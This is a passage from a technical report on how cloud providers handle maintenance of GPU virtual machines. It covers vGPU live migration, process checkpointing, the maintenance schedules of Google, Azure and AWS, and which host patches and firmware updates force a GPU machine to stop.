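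Driver versions are a more serious restriction for host maintenance. Migration fails if the vGPU driver differs between the source and destination hosts, according to Red Hat's *Live migrating a virtual machine with an attached NVIDIA vGPU*. A provider using Red Hat's software therefore has to stop VMs to update the driver, because it cannot migrate them live from hosts with the old version to hosts with the new one. These updates often contain security fixes. NVIDIA issued five updates to version 18 of its vGPU software after the initial release, and three contained such fixes, according to its *Virtual GPU Software R570 for Microsoft Windows Server Release Notes*.

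Mixing versions also causes problems on VMware's hypervisor. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* lists a failed migration from version 20.1 to 20.0 and Linux VMs that hang after moving to a host with a newer version.

The customer's software can also prevent a move. On Windows Server, a VM cannot migrate if it uses debuggers, profilers or unified memory from CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. Unified memory lets a program treat processor and GPU memory as one pool. NVIDIA turns it on by default for the vGPUs that support it, so an administrator has to turn it off before those VMs can move. Red Hat adds that the pause itself may make some GPU programs stop or crash, and recommends testing them first.

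Windows Server 2025 is the least suitable of the main options for AI. Microsoft's *GPU partitioning* says that NVIDIA's driver does not support live migration there, but this appears out of date, since NVIDIA announced support in version 18.0. The release notes for that version limit GPU partitioning to GPUs such as the L40S and A40, not the A100 or H100. If a host's processor cannot track DMA writes, Windows restarts the VM instead of moving it.

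Even on supported hardware, the feature does not always work. In May 2026 a user of NVIDIA's developer forum reported, in *GPU-P Live Migration fails in Hyper-V 2025 cluster with NVIDIA A16 cards*, that every migration attempt aborted immediately. According to their settings, the destination host could accept incoming migrations, but the VM could not be moved off its current host. This is one person's account and might reflect a configuration error, though Attar-Khorasani and colleagues also mention reported difficulties with the Windows implementation.

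NVIDIA's lists of known issues include faults that matter more for AI. In March 2026, NVIDIA's *vGPU migration fails for GPUs that include a GSP* (2026) described a fault in version 20.0 affecting GPUs with a GPU System Processor, a small on-board processor that does part of the driver's work. After the migration failed, the guest's graphics driver would not load. By November, this fault was no longer on NVIDIA's list for Ubuntu hosts, but the list included others from versions 20.0 to 20.2. CUDA and deep-learning applications could fail with memory errors after a migration, and whole VMs could crash. NVIDIA marks these faults as limited to those versions, so a later release has presumably fixed them.

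If the VM crashes on arrival, the customer can lose more work than in a planned stop. A customer who expects only a 21-second pause may not save a checkpoint beforehand, as they could before a planned reboot, and the crash then loses all the work since the last checkpoint.

### Moving the process instead of the VM

Software inside the guest can avoid the hypervisor's problem altogether. It can save only the programs that use the GPU, then restart them in another VM. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, do this by combining CRIU, an open-source tool that saves running Linux processes to files, with cuda-checkpoint, an NVIDIA utility that saves GPU state through NVIDIA's driver. For an NVIDIA GPU, the sequence is:

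1. Lock the driver, so that the program cannot submit new GPU work, and wait for current operations to finish. If this takes more than 10 seconds, CRIUgpu gives up and tries to return the program to its original state.
2. Copy the GPU's memory and other state into the host computer's ordinary memory, then release the GPU.
3. Save the program, which no longer refers to any GPU hardware, as CRIU would save any other.
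4. On the new machine, restore the program, load the GPU state back onto a GPU and unlock the driver.

In step 2, "host computer" means the machine running the program. For a rented VM, that is the VM itself, so the VM's memory must have enough free space for everything on the GPU.

Older tools intercepted and logged every call a program made to the GPU's software libraries, then replayed the log afterwards. This slowed the program even when nobody was taking a checkpoint. CRIUgpu adds no overhead during normal operation because the driver saves the GPU's state. It also supports AMD GPUs through AMD's driver.

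Saving and restoring are slow, however. Stoyanov and colleagues measured a job training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on one H100, with 54 GB in the GPU's memory. The checkpoint took 77 seconds and the restore took 39, not counting the time to send the files to another machine. Writing to a hard disk accounted for 47 of the 77 seconds, so faster storage would shorten the checkpoint. Adding GPUs made checkpoints slower. A much smaller model took 13 seconds to checkpoint on one A100 and 55 seconds on four.

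The new machine must have the same type and number of GPUs. At the time of the tests, cuda-checkpoint did not work with NCCL, the NVIDIA library that most multi-GPU training jobs use to exchange data, and CRIUgpu covered only jobs on a single machine. CRIUgpu could therefore save a small experiment but not a large training run.

PhoenixOS, first called PARALLELGPUOS, shortens the interruption by saving GPU state while the program runs. This requires a record of which memory has changed, which the GPU does not supply. *PARALLELGPUOS* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system instead predicts which blocks of memory each GPU program will read or write, then checks the prediction as the program runs. This allows a form of pre-copy for GPUs without new hardware. *Green Distributed AI Training* (2025) cites an interruption of less than a second for PhoenixOS on a 13-billion-parameter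 Llama 2 model, compared with tens of seconds for a whole migration on Singularity, an earlier Microsoft system. When the interruption is this short, sending the data becomes the larger part of the migration.

These tools all restore work onto the same kind of GPU. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) are trying to remove that restriction with *hetGPU*, which compiles GPU programs into a form meant to run on any vendor's GPU. In early tests, they report moving a running program between different makes of GPU. This is difficult because the compiler reorders and removes instructions, so a position in one GPU's machine code may have no exact counterpart in another's.

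Training software can move its own state more easily because it can wait for the end of a step, when no GPU program is partway through running. *MonkeyTree* (2026) tests this with a job on four servers with one A100 each. After the current step, the system sends one worker's 12 GB of weights and optimiser state over a 100 Gb/s network in 3.19 seconds, and the job resumes with a replacement worker. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that sends the state directly between GPUs without writing it to storage, and also completes moves in seconds.

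A cloud provider cannot use any of these methods without the customer's help. They run inside the guest operating system, which the customer controls and the provider usually cannot access. The replacement VM also has its own network address and disks, which the customer has to reconnect. Process-level migration suits services where the provider also manages the guest software. For an ordinary rented VM, the provider can only notify the customer, who then has to move the work.

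### Why large clouds still use passthrough for AI machines

Google and Microsoft exclude their GPU VMs from live migration even though vGPU migration exists. Google does not give a reason, so the explanation here is inferred from the vendors' technical documentation.

Speed is probably not the main reason. Microsoft recommends passthrough on Windows Server when a workload needs the full GPU, for example to train a large model, but on other hypervisors a vGPU can also be a full GPU. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a single vGPU scores lower in benchmarks than the same GPU with passthrough. NVIDIA attributes this partly to a limit on frame rates, which affects graphics rather than AI. The vGPU also has less memory. The host software can reserve slightly over 3 GB of a 48 GB L40S under NVIDIA's formula, before a further deduction for error correction. Losing 6% of a GPU's memory matters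 on hardware this expensive, but some customers would accept it in return for fewer interruptions.

The link between host and guest drivers looks like a bigger obstacle. With passthrough, customers can install whichever driver their software needs. With a vGPU, the guest's driver can be no newer than the host's vGPU software and at most one major version older. If a provider upgrades a host too far, the vGPU stops working in every VM that still has an old driver, but if it upgrades too slowly, customers cannot install new drivers. This would be hard to manage across thousands of customers with different software. The provider would also have to run NVIDIA's licensing system and trust a large piece of NVIDIA's software on every host.

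A company that runs its own data centre has less difficulty because it controls both the hosts and the guests and can keep their drivers matched. This may be why VMware, which sells mainly to such companies, has developed the feature further than the large clouds have.

Demand may also be limited. Large training jobs can restart from a checkpoint. A large inference service usually runs many copies of its model, so it can take one out of use while the others handle its traffic. Customers with unsaved work on a single GPU VM are probably numerous, but they account for a small share of the GPUs in a cloud that also hosts frontier AI developers. Building vGPU migration for them would mean running a second kind of GPU host, with its own software to test and patch.

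## What Google, Microsoft and Amazon do with GPU machines during maintenance

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all interrupt a GPU VM when its host needs maintenance that cannot be done while the VM is running. Google stops the VM, Microsoft restarts it on another host, and Amazon usually reboots it. The providers differ most in how often they interrupt VMs, how much notice they give and how much control customers have over the timing.

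### Google's intervals and notice periods

Google has required GPU VMs to stop for host maintenance since 2017 or earlier. Rahman (2017), in *GPU instances failing to be created*, encountered this rule when trying to rent a VM with one K80 GPU. Customers can set their VMs to restart automatically after maintenance.

Google publishes three sets of figures for these stops that appear to conflict. Its general guide to GPU maintenance gives a typical frequency of once every two weeks, with one hour's notice. *Manage host events across compute instances* lists at least 90 days between events, and 90 days' notice, for most of Google's large AI machines. Google's documentation on live migration lists only 10 minutes' notice for some of those machines.

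The intervals differ because they apply to different VM types. Two weeks is the general figure for GPU VMs, but the A3 and A4 series, which have NVIDIA's H100 or newer GPUs, follow their own schedule. The notice periods differ because Google warns these customers twice. It publishes the date of the maintenance window up to 90 days ahead in its logs and in the VM's metadata, which is information about the VM that it can look up. A second metadata value changes 10 or 60 minutes before the VM stops. Software in the VM can check that value regularly and save its work when it changes.

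| GPU VM type | Time between planned events | Advance notice | Final warning | Data on local SSDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4X, A4, A3 Ultra | At least 90 days | 90 days | 10 minutes | Kept |
| A3 Mega, A3 High with eight GPUs | At least 90 days | 90 days | 60 minutes | Kept |
| A3 Edge | At least 30 days | 7 days | 60 minutes | Not listed as kept |
| Other GPU types | About 2 weeks | Only the final warning | 60 minutes | Lost |

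A VM on the 90-day schedule therefore stops about four times a year for planned maintenance, and one on the two-week schedule about 26 times.

Google says the frequencies are approximate and warns that it may occasionally do maintenance more often, as happened in 2020. Google Cloud's *Elevated frequency of Host Maintenance events on GCE instances* (2020) told customers that VMs with both GPUs and SSDs had been going through maintenance unusually often since August. Google was preparing a firmware update to fix the problem and suggested switching to V100 GPUs in the meantime.

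The need to stop the VM does not explain the 90-day interval. Google also stops its H4D machines, which have no GPUs, but Google Cloud's *Manage host events across H4D VMs* lists a minimum of only 30 days between events for them, with seven days' notice. Google probably chose the longer interval because interruptions are so expensive for AI customers. As a result, routine fixes that require a stop may take longer to reach those customers' hosts.

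A stop can erase data on local SSDs as well as in memory, but Google's advice about the SSDs is inconsistent. Google warns in its general guide that a stop for maintenance makes their data unrecoverable, yet it lists most of the large AI machine types as keeping that data. The warning presumably applies to the other types. Data on network disks survives in either case.

Customers can start the maintenance themselves at any time during the notice period, so those with 90 days' notice can fit it around a training run. Postponing it appears to be harder, because the latest start time a customer can choose in Google's examples is the one already scheduled. Google starts the maintenance automatically when the window opens, and each window lasts two to four hours. Customers can rehearse a maintenance event on A3 Mega, A3 High and A3 Edge machines, but not on the newer A3 Ultra, A4 and A4X.

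### Grouped scheduling of reserved capacity

Customers who need hundreds of GPU hosts usually reserve them in advance. Google divides these reservations into blocks and sub-blocks. Google Cloud's *Manage host events across reservations* describes two ways to schedule maintenance on the hosts: grouped, where the hosts share one maintenance window, and independent, where each VM has its own.

Whether VMs stop together or at different times matters a great deal for training. In the earlier example, a job runs on 1,024 GPUs spread over 128 VMs, and the whole job halts whenever one VM stops. If each VM stops once every 90 days, all at different times, the job halts 128 times in that period, or about 1.4 times a day. With grouped scheduling, it halts once in 90 days.

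Grouped maintenance is a problem for an inference service that runs many copies of a model in one reservation, because it takes all the copies down together, whereas independent maintenance leaves most of them running.

Customers can also start maintenance early on a whole reservation, a block or a sub-block. They can apply it to all the hosts, only those with running VMs, or only those without. A customer with idle hosts could therefore update those first, move its work onto them and then update the rest. This manual substitute for live migration works only if the customer is paying for spare GPUs.

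### Emergency repairs and urgent security fixes

Google Cloud defines emergency maintenance on its AI machines, which it calls "emergent maintenance", as a response to an impending host failure or another hardware issue. Customers see reason codes for faults in disks, memory, network cards, NVLink connections and GPUs, including overheating, but none for security.

By default, Google gives a few hours' notice of these repairs. For reserved hosts, customers can extend the notice to at least seven days, which gives them time to finish a job but leaves it running on hardware that may be failing. If the hardware fails first, the VM can take up to an hour to stop.

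Google Cloud's *Monitor and plan for a host maintenance event* divides disruptive maintenance into "scheduled" and "unscheduled". Most VMs get at least seven days' notice of scheduled events. Unscheduled events include critical or urgent updates, such as urgent security fixes. Google tries to give as much notice of these as it can, but this is usually much less than for scheduled events, and Google does not commit to a minimum.

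The seven-day option for repairs would not help here, because Google offers it for hosts that have had an error or that the customer has reported as faulty. The 90-day interval is not guaranteed, so it wouldn't prevent an urgent stop either. Customers might still have some control over the timing, since in one of Google's examples the customer can start an unscheduled event early when its reason is "planned update".

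STACKIT, a smaller German cloud provider, announced in *Urgent Security fix for Compute Instances* (2025) that it had to update all its VMs immediately because of a newly disclosed vulnerability. Most VMs stayed up during the update, but STACKIT automatically rebooted the GPU VMs, including those rented through its Kubernetes service. It said it had decided to do this at short notice after weighing the security benefit against the disruption.

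### Microsoft's self-service window

Microsoft excludes Azure's N-series GPU VMs from both live migration and memory-preserving updates, its term for the short pause it uses to update most other VMs. An N-series VM therefore has to restart for any update except one that doesn't affect it at all, such as a hot patch.

Microsoft does not publish how often it reboots N-series (GPU) VMs for planned maintenance. It calls such reboots rare, but that description covers all Azure VMs, most of which it can pause instead. N-series customers can therefore expect more frequent reboots than the average Azure customer.

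Before a reboot, Microsoft notifies the customer and opens a self-service window, during which the customer can choose when to start the maintenance. The window typically lasts 35 days according to one part of Microsoft's guide and four weeks according to another. According to the version of the guide for Azure's China regions, it is typically 14 days when Microsoft is retiring the hardware. The 35 days do not apply to urgent maintenance, for which Microsoft, like Google, states no minimum.

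When a customer starts the maintenance, Microsoft redeploys the VM to an updated host, erasing the VM's memory and temporary disk. Redeployment requires a free host with the right GPUs. If an error occurs, the operation stops before the VM is updated, and the customer can try again. Once the window for customers to start the maintenance closes, Microsoft does it on its own schedule.

In this later phase, Microsoft staggers the reboots so that a customer's VMs do not all go down at once. It updates one availability zone (a separate site within a region) at a time. Customers can also place VMs in an availability set, which Azure divides into up to 20 groups and updates one group at a time.

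Staggering protects a service that runs many copies of the same program, but it can interrupt a training job that needs all its VMs as many as 20 times instead of once. During the self-service window, the customer can avoid this by stopping the job and starting maintenance on every VM together. The result is similar to Google's grouped scheduling, but the customer has to organise it.

### How Azure's list of exclusions changed

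Microsoft has reduced the number of VM series that it cannot live-migrate. In August 2020, the list was G, M, N and H, as quoted in *Azure M Series Infrastructure Maintenance* (Lawani, 2020). Lawani, a Microsoft employee, asked whether M-series VMs would therefore have to reboot during maintenance, and a colleague confirmed that VMs in all four series would.

Microsoft's global guide has since changed its list of excluded series to G, L, N and H, and states that most of the M series is now eligible. The guide for the China regions excludes only N and H. Its wording is probably newer, because it includes an example dated April 2026, although the difference could be regional.

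The series Microsoft removed from the list have large memory (M and G) or fast local storage (L). Both slow migration, but a provider can address that with faster networks and better copying, without a device vendor's help. The N series has GPUs, and the H series, like Google's H4D, is for scientific computing on tightly connected machines. Microsoft does not explain the changes.

According to both versions of the guide, G and L do not support memory-preserving updates. If the newer list applies everywhere, Microsoft can move those VMs before it updates their hosts, and only N and H have neither option.

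### Amazon's scheduled events

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers NVIDIA GPUs mainly in its P and G series, and its own Trainium AI chips in the Trn series. It calls maintenance that affects a VM a scheduled event and, in AWS's *Scheduled events for Amazon EC2 instances*, divides these into five types:

- **Instance reboot:** the VM restarts on the same host, which AWS services during the reboot.
- **System reboot:** the VM restarts on a different host.
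- **Instance stop:** AWS stops the VM, which moves to a new host when the customer starts it again.
- **Instance retirement:** AWS stops the VM, or deletes it permanently if its root disk is local to the host.
- **System maintenance:** work on the network or power supply temporarily affects the VM.

A reboot on the same host takes about 30 seconds, and one that moves the VM takes several minutes, according to AWS's *Manage Amazon EC2 instances scheduled for reboot*. Network maintenance briefly cuts the VM's connection. Power maintenance takes the VM offline and then reboots it, which normally takes a few minutes, according to AWS's *Manage Amazon EC2 instances scheduled for maintenance*.

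AWS describes all these events as infrequent but gives no figure. The design of its hosts may be one reason they are infrequent. *The components of the Nitro System* states that AWS can replace its hypervisor, and the control firmware on its network and storage cards, while VMs keep running. If that also works for VMs with GPUs, AWS has less need to interrupt them for security patches than Microsoft does.

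When AWS reboots a VM, the VM keeps its IP address, and the data on its local disks survives even if the VM moves to a new host. Stopping the VM erases those disks.

### What Amazon's customers can move or start early

AWS customers can move some events to another date. Since July 2021, they have also been able to set weekly time windows for events that reboot, stop or terminate their VMs (AWS, *Amazon EC2 now supports custom time windows for Scheduled Events*, 2021). A company could use these windows to keep maintenance out of working hours.

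Before May 2025, if AWS had scheduled a reboot, a customer who rebooted the VM early got it back on the same host, with the event still pending. According to AWS's *Announcing customer-initiated reboot migrations for EC2 Scheduled Events* (2025), an early reboot now moves the VM to different hardware and clears the event, if AWS had planned to move the VM anyway. If AWS had planned to reboot the VM on the same host, rebooting early still achieves nothing, because AWS does the maintenance only at the scheduled time.

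The feature excludes most VMs that matter for AI. It does not work for VMs with local disks, VMs that use AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA, a fast network connection for jobs spread over many machines) or bare-metal servers. According to AWS's *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types*, every VM type in the P5 family, from the one with a single H100 to those with eight H200s, has local disks and an EFA connection. G-series and Trainium VMs with local disks or EFA are also excluded.

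A P5 customer who wants to act before a system reboot has to stop the VM and start it again, which erases the local disks. If GPUs are scarce, the customer may also have to wait for a free host. A customer who doesn't do this has to wait for the reboot, or reschedule it if AWS allows that.

AWS publishes firmer dates for Dedicated Hosts, which are physical servers that one customer rents whole. When one of these degrades or needs planned maintenance, AWS allocates a replacement and moves the VMs to it. AWS's *How host maintenance works for Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts* sets out the timing:

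| How the VM moves | When |
|---|---|
| Live migration | Within 24 hours, with notification afterwards |
| Reboot on the replacement host | 14 days after notice, and the customer can move the date by up to 7 days |
| No automatic move: AWS stops or retires the VM | 28 days after notice |

For the reboots, AWS reserves capacity on the replacement host until the scheduled date. The customer can stop and restart the VM any time before then. AWS stops charging for the old host as soon as the process begins and charges for the new one only once it is available, according to AWS's *Host maintenance for Amazon EC2 Dedicated Host*.

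### Whether Amazon can live-migrate GPU and Trainium machines

In *Compute innovation for any application, anywhere*, a talk available as a transcript on a Chinese developers' site, an AWS speaker said the company performs millions of live migrations a week. AWS extended live migration to Dedicated Hosts in October 2024 (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts now supports live migration-based host maintenance*, 2024). Its rules for Dedicated Hosts state that the maintenance method depends on the VM, but they don't list which types can be migrated live.

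An earlier edition of the Dedicated Host guide, which AWS published for its China regions, covers only maintenance by reboot. The accelerated types it lists are G3, G5g, P2, P3 and Inf1 (which uses an AWS inference chip). AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Host recovery* lists the same five for automatic restarts after a failure. Neither list includes the P4, P5 or Trainium types. But both of these older lists concern restarting a VM, which is much easier than moving it live, so whether a type is listed is only weak evidence about live migration.

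AWS probably doesn't live-migrate P and G series instances. Its hypervisor assigns GPUs to VMs as devices, so the obstacles to migrating VMs with passthrough GPUs apply. Switching to NVIDIA's vGPU software would be awkward because AWS deliberately built its hypervisor without support for device drivers.

The outlook for live migration is less certain for Trainium, because AWS designs both the chip and the hypervisor and could build a way to save and restore the chip's state without waiting for another vendor. AWS has not announced one, and neither has Google, which is in the same position with its TPUs. It is safest for customers to assume that all these VMs will have to reboot.

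### Bare-metal GPU rental

Some providers, including Oracle and CoreWeave, rent GPU servers as bare metal. The customer gets a whole physical server and installs an operating system directly on it, with no hypervisor from the provider. The customer patches that operating system and decides when to reboot. A flaw that lets a VM break out into its host is a threat only if the customer runs its own VMs on the server.

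Bare-metal machines are still interrupted, because without a hypervisor the provider cannot live-migrate the customer's workload to another server. Google Cloud stops its bare-metal machines for maintenance and then restarts them, as it does with GPU VMs that customers have set to restart.

The provider also remains responsible for the firmware in the motherboard, management controller, network cards and GPUs. This firmware needs more protection than it does under a VM, where providers commonly rely on the hypervisor to stop customers from changing it. Without a hypervisor, a malicious customer might leave altered firmware behind for whoever rents the server next.

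AWS, which also rents out bare-metal servers, uses a separate security chip on the motherboard to prevent this. The chip blocks the server's main processors from updating any firmware and, at start-up, holds them in reset until AWS's controller has checked the BIOS and other firmware. AWS can update its own cards while the server runs, but a new BIOS would normally take effect only after a restart. Providers without such hardware probably need the customer's cooperation more often to update firmware.

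Crusoe and Nebius both rent out VMs, so renting from a specialist AI cloud does not always mean using bare metal. Nebius labels each maintenance event with a reason code and asks the customer to stop and start the VM.

### The three providers compared

Google publishes the most precise maintenance schedule and gives by far the longest notice to customers with its largest AI machines. Microsoft offers a long maintenance window but does not publish how often maintenance happens. AWS gives the least information about GPU VMs on ordinary shared hosts.

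| | Google, most large AI types | Google, other GPU types | Azure N series | AWS P, G and Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the VM | Stops, with optional restart | Stops, with optional restart | Restarts on an updated host | Usually reboots, on the same host or a new one |
| How often | At least 90 days apart | About every 2 weeks (A3 Edge: at least 30 days apart) | No figure | "Infrequent", no figure |
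| Notice of planned maintenance | 90 days, then a final 10 or 60 minutes | 60 minutes (A3 Edge: 7 days) | Self-service window, typically 35 days | By email, with no general minimum; 14 days for reboots on Dedicated Hosts |
| Notice of urgent fixes | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No figure |
| Data lost | Memory | Memory and usually local SSDs | Memory and temporary disk | Memory; also local disks if the VM stops |
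| Starting early | Yes, for one VM or a whole reservation | A3 Edge only | Yes, during the window | By rebooting, but not with local disks or EFA; otherwise by stopping and starting |
| Postponing | No documented way | No documented way | Only within the window | Some events; up to 7 days on Dedicated Hosts |

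## Which patches force a GPU machine to stop

A provider can apply many fixes while a host and its GPUs keep running. The lack of live migration delays only the patches that require emptying the host or resetting the GPU. Whether a patch requires either depends on where the flaw is in the host's software.

Interruptions also differ in what they destroy. A pause destroys nothing. A GPU reset clears the GPU's memory, so programs using the GPU fail even if the VM stays up. A host reboot ends every VM on the host. A power cycle, which turns the hardware off and on again, also ends every VM, but some chips need one because they load new firmware only when they power up.

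### How livepatching works

Linux's form of hot patching is called livepatching. The Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch* describes how it replaces a flawed function in a running kernel:

1. A developer writes a corrected version of the function and packages it as a kernel module, a piece of code that Linux can load without rebooting. The module names the function it replaces.
2. The administrator loads the module. Linux looks up the old function's address and rejects the patch if it can't find it.
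3. Linux redirects calls to the function. The compiler leaves a hook at the start of most kernel functions, which developers normally use for tracing. Linux attaches a handler to the hook, and the handler sends each call to the new version before the old one has touched its inputs.
4. Linux moves tasks (running threads) to the new version one at a time. It first checks which functions each sleeping task is partway through. If the flawed function is not among them, the task uses the new version from then on.
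5. Linux switches the remaining tasks when they next leave the kernel, for example at the end of a system call. Every 15 seconds it interrupts any that are left.

Live patching the host kernel usually takes a few seconds. On a KVM host, each of a VM's virtual processors is a task, so the guest keeps running while Linux switches those tasks to the patched code. A passed-through GPU is not affected, because its work does not go through the host kernel.

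Linux switches each task to the patched code all at once because a patch may change several functions that must be consistent with each other, for example in the order they take locks. A task that mixed old and new versions could deadlock or corrupt data.

A task that never leaves the old function can delay the patch indefinitely. It also blocks the next patch, because Linux can have only one in transition at a time. An administrator can force the switch, but should then plan a reboot and apply no more livepatches until the machine has rebooted.

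### What livepatching cannot change

Livepatching replaces functions, not data, so it cannot directly apply a fix that changes a data structure. The *patch-author-guide.md* for kpatch, a tool that builds livepatches, explains how developers work around this.

One of its examples is a fix to KVM's code for AMD processors. KVM keeps an array of functions, one for each reason that a guest can hand control back to the host. The original fix added an entry to this array, which is unsafe in a livepatch because tasks that have not yet switched to the patched code may still be using the array. Only one function reads the array, so the livepatch changes that function to check for the new case first and leaves the array unchanged.

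If a fix needs a new field in a structure, the developer can use a shadow variable. Linux stores the field in separate memory and finds it through the address of the original structure, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Shadow Variables*. Structures created before the patch may not have the new field, so the patched code must handle structures with and without it.

Code that runs only at boot needs another workaround, because it has usually finished before the patch loads. The developer may have to repair its results separately. For example, a livepatch for one networking flaw can raise a stored limit from 100 to 1,000 by running a short routine as it loads.

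Many fixes that look impossible to livepatch can therefore be livepatched with enough work. This requires someone who understands both the fix and the affected code, and kpatch warns that even a patch that builds successfully may be unsafe to apply.

This extra work can conflict with the need to patch quickly. In June 2026 Microsoft replaced a planned Windows Server hotpatch with an update that required a restart. According to Microsoft's *June 9, 2026—Baseline* (2026), the company did this because someone had publicly disclosed a flaw outside the usual process and it wanted to protect devices as quickly as possible. The update was for an operating system that customers run in their VMs, not for Azure's hosts, but a host flaw disclosed the same way could force the same choice.

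### Updates that Google and Amazon apply in the background

On a KVM host, each VM also depends on a user-space hypervisor program such as QEMU, which kernel livepatching does not cover. Installing a new version does not update the copies already running, and restarting a copy ends its VM. A provider can live-migrate an ordinary VM to a new copy, but it has to hand a GPU VM over to a new copy on the same host or wait until the VM next stops.

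Google Cloud says it applies some "non-disruptive lightweight upgrades for the hypervisor and network" in the background. It says this in its guide to H4D machines, which it cannot live-migrate, so these upgrades evidently don't require moving the VM. Google does not say which changes count as lightweight.

AWS says that it can replace its entire Nitro hypervisor while it is running, with an almost imperceptible effect on performance. It also updates each of its network and storage cards separately, with cryptographically signed packages. AWS concludes that it no longer has to weigh customers' experience against security when it plans updates to the Nitro System.

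Nitro's design makes this plausible because the hypervisor has no network stack, general-purpose file system or device drivers, which leaves less for a new version to take over from the old one. But AWS doesn't give a measurement of the pause or say whether these updates cover VMs with GPUs. The hypervisor assigns GPUs to VMs and recovers from hardware errors, so a new version would have to take over both jobs while the GPUs kept working.

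The claim also doesn't cover everything on the host. A new BIOS would normally still need a restart, and GPU firmware comes from the GPU's vendor. BIOS and GPU firmware updates are more likely than hypervisor updates to explain why AWS still schedules reboots.

### Late loading of processor microcode

Microcode is low-level code inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions. Intel and AMD fix some processor flaws by releasing new microcode. The processor loses the update when it loses power, so the kernel or the BIOS has to load it again at every boot.

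The kernel normally loads microcode very early in boot, before other software can depend on the old version. It can also load microcode on a running system, which is called late loading. A successful late load pauses the VMs briefly but doesn't shut them down.

The pause is necessary because the two threads of a processor core share the same microcode. If one thread installs an update while the other is using an instruction that the update changes, the result is unpredictable. Linux therefore makes all the processors wait in a loop until the update is finished. Yu, Petkov and Raj warn in *The Linux Microcode Loader* that this does not remove the danger, because Linux cannot block some interrupts, including those that report hardware errors.

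Late loading can also remove a feature that software is using. Suppose version 2 of a processor's microcode removes a register, and the provider updates a running machine from version 1 to version 3. Any program that then uses the register causes a fault. On a cloud host, this could affect the guests' kernels as well as the provider's, since they all checked the processor's features when they booted.

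Yu and colleagues conclude that there is basically no way to declare an update suitable for late loading. Linux has disabled late loading by default since version 5.19. To make it safer, a patch by the kernel developer Gleixner adds an optional check that cancels the load if the version already running is not a safe starting point. Petkov, who works at AMD, proposed a documentation note saying that vendors don't release updates for late loading if the updates change features visible to software. This presumably describes AMD's practice, because the example of the missing register concerns Intel's processors.

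A provider that tests each update on its own hardware can turn late loading back on. It would still have to reboot for some important fixes, such as those that add a processor control the kernel must detect and start using at boot.

### Firmware that needs a power cycle

Updating firmware has two steps: writing the new version to the component's storage, and activating it. The DGX B200, NVIDIA's own server with eight GPUs, shows how much activation differs between components. Cloud providers often build their own servers, so the details vary. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, activation works as follows:

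- **Management controller:** it needs only a reset of its own. This controller is a small separate computer through which the operator manages the server remotely.
- **BIOS, PCIe switches and the GPU tray:** they need a power cycle of the whole server. The GPU tray holds the GPUs and the NVSwitch chips.
- **Security chips that verify firmware, and programmable logic chips on the boards:** they need a full loss of mains power. The operator unplugs every power supply or switches them all off through an external power unit.

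A VM can keep running through the first kind of update but not the other two. Resetting one GPU is not enough to activate its firmware, even if the other seven belong to different customers. Cutting all power activates every pending update, so a provider can combine several fixes in one stop.

Installing the firmware also takes time. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* covers a release with security fixes for the GPU tray. Updating from the previous version takes about 11 minutes for the GPU tray and about 69 minutes for the motherboard tray, even if the operator updates the motherboard tray's components in parallel. The management controller alone accounts for 25 minutes. A provider might install some of the firmware before stopping the VM, but NVIDIA doesn't promise that GPUs can keep working during the update.

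On NVIDIA's newer rack-scale systems, even a management controller update stops the VM. In NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update*, the operator shuts down a server's processors and GPUs before cycling its standby power, which also runs the management controller. An update that would leave a VM running on a DGX B200 therefore stops it on a GB200.

### Network cards and NVLink switches

Network cards are the least predictable layer. NVIDIA's firmware tool offers up to three ways to activate an update, depending on how much the new version differs from the running one:

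- a live patch, during which the driver and the network link stay up
- a driver restart and a reset of the card's connection to the server
- a reboot of the server

The VM keeps running when its network card is reset, but it loses its connection for a while. With a passed-through card, the driver runs inside the guest, so the customer would have to cooperate with the reset. A reset would also break the card's RDMA connections, which could make a training job fail even though none of its VMs had stopped.

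Offload cards are network cards with their own processors and operating system that take over networking and storage work from the host. NVIDIA says a driver restart and card reset can now replace a server power cycle on its BlueField offload cards. The provider can also send an update through the server's management controller without affecting service, according to NVIDIA's *Types and Methods of Updating BlueField Software Image*, but the card then uses the old version until the next power cycle. Lenovo does a full power cycle after updating the ConnectX-8 network cards in GB300 racks.

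Operators can maintain NVLink switches on their own schedule in NVIDIA's GB200 racks, where the switches are separate trays with their own operating system, but not in a DGX B200, where they sit on the GPU tray. Updating a rack switch's firmware or operating system requires rebooting the switch, which the operator can postpone, according to NVIDIA's switch manual. The rack's VMs stay up during the reboot, but their GPUs lose the links through that switch, so a job spread across the rack would probably fail or have to pause.

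### The host's GPU driver

With ordinary passthrough, the GPU's driver runs in the guest, so the provider has one less piece of complex software to patch. This partly offsets the loss of live migration.

A host with vGPUs runs NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager. NVIDIA instructs administrators updating it on VMware's hypervisor to power off all VMs, put the host into maintenance mode, install the new version and reboot the host. The reboot is necessary even though the installer displays a message that it isn't. A 2026 workaround for XenServer, another hypervisor, also ends with a host reboot, according to NVIDIA.

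On VMware's hypervisor, the administrator may be able to migrate the VMs away first, if the driver versions are compatible.

### The layers compared

| Layer | How the provider applies a fix | Does a running GPU VM survive? | What it requires | Vendor or developer source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-space part of the hypervisor | Replaces the running program | Only if the provider can hand the VM over to the new version | A brief pause, or a VM restart | AWS, Google Cloud |
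| Host kernel, small fix | Livepatch | Yes | No interruption | Linux kernel documentation |
| Host kernel, complex change | New kernel | Not usually; Azure excludes its GPU VMs from updates that preserve memory | Host reboot | kpatch |
| Processor microcode | Late loading, or loading at boot | Yes with late loading, if the update is safe | A brief pause, or a host reboot | Yu and colleagues |
| Motherboard firmware | Writes it, then restarts the server | No | Power cycle | NVIDIA |
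| Management controller | Writes it, then resets the controller | Yes on a DGX B200, no on a GB200 | Controller reset, or a power cycle | NVIDIA, NVIDIA |
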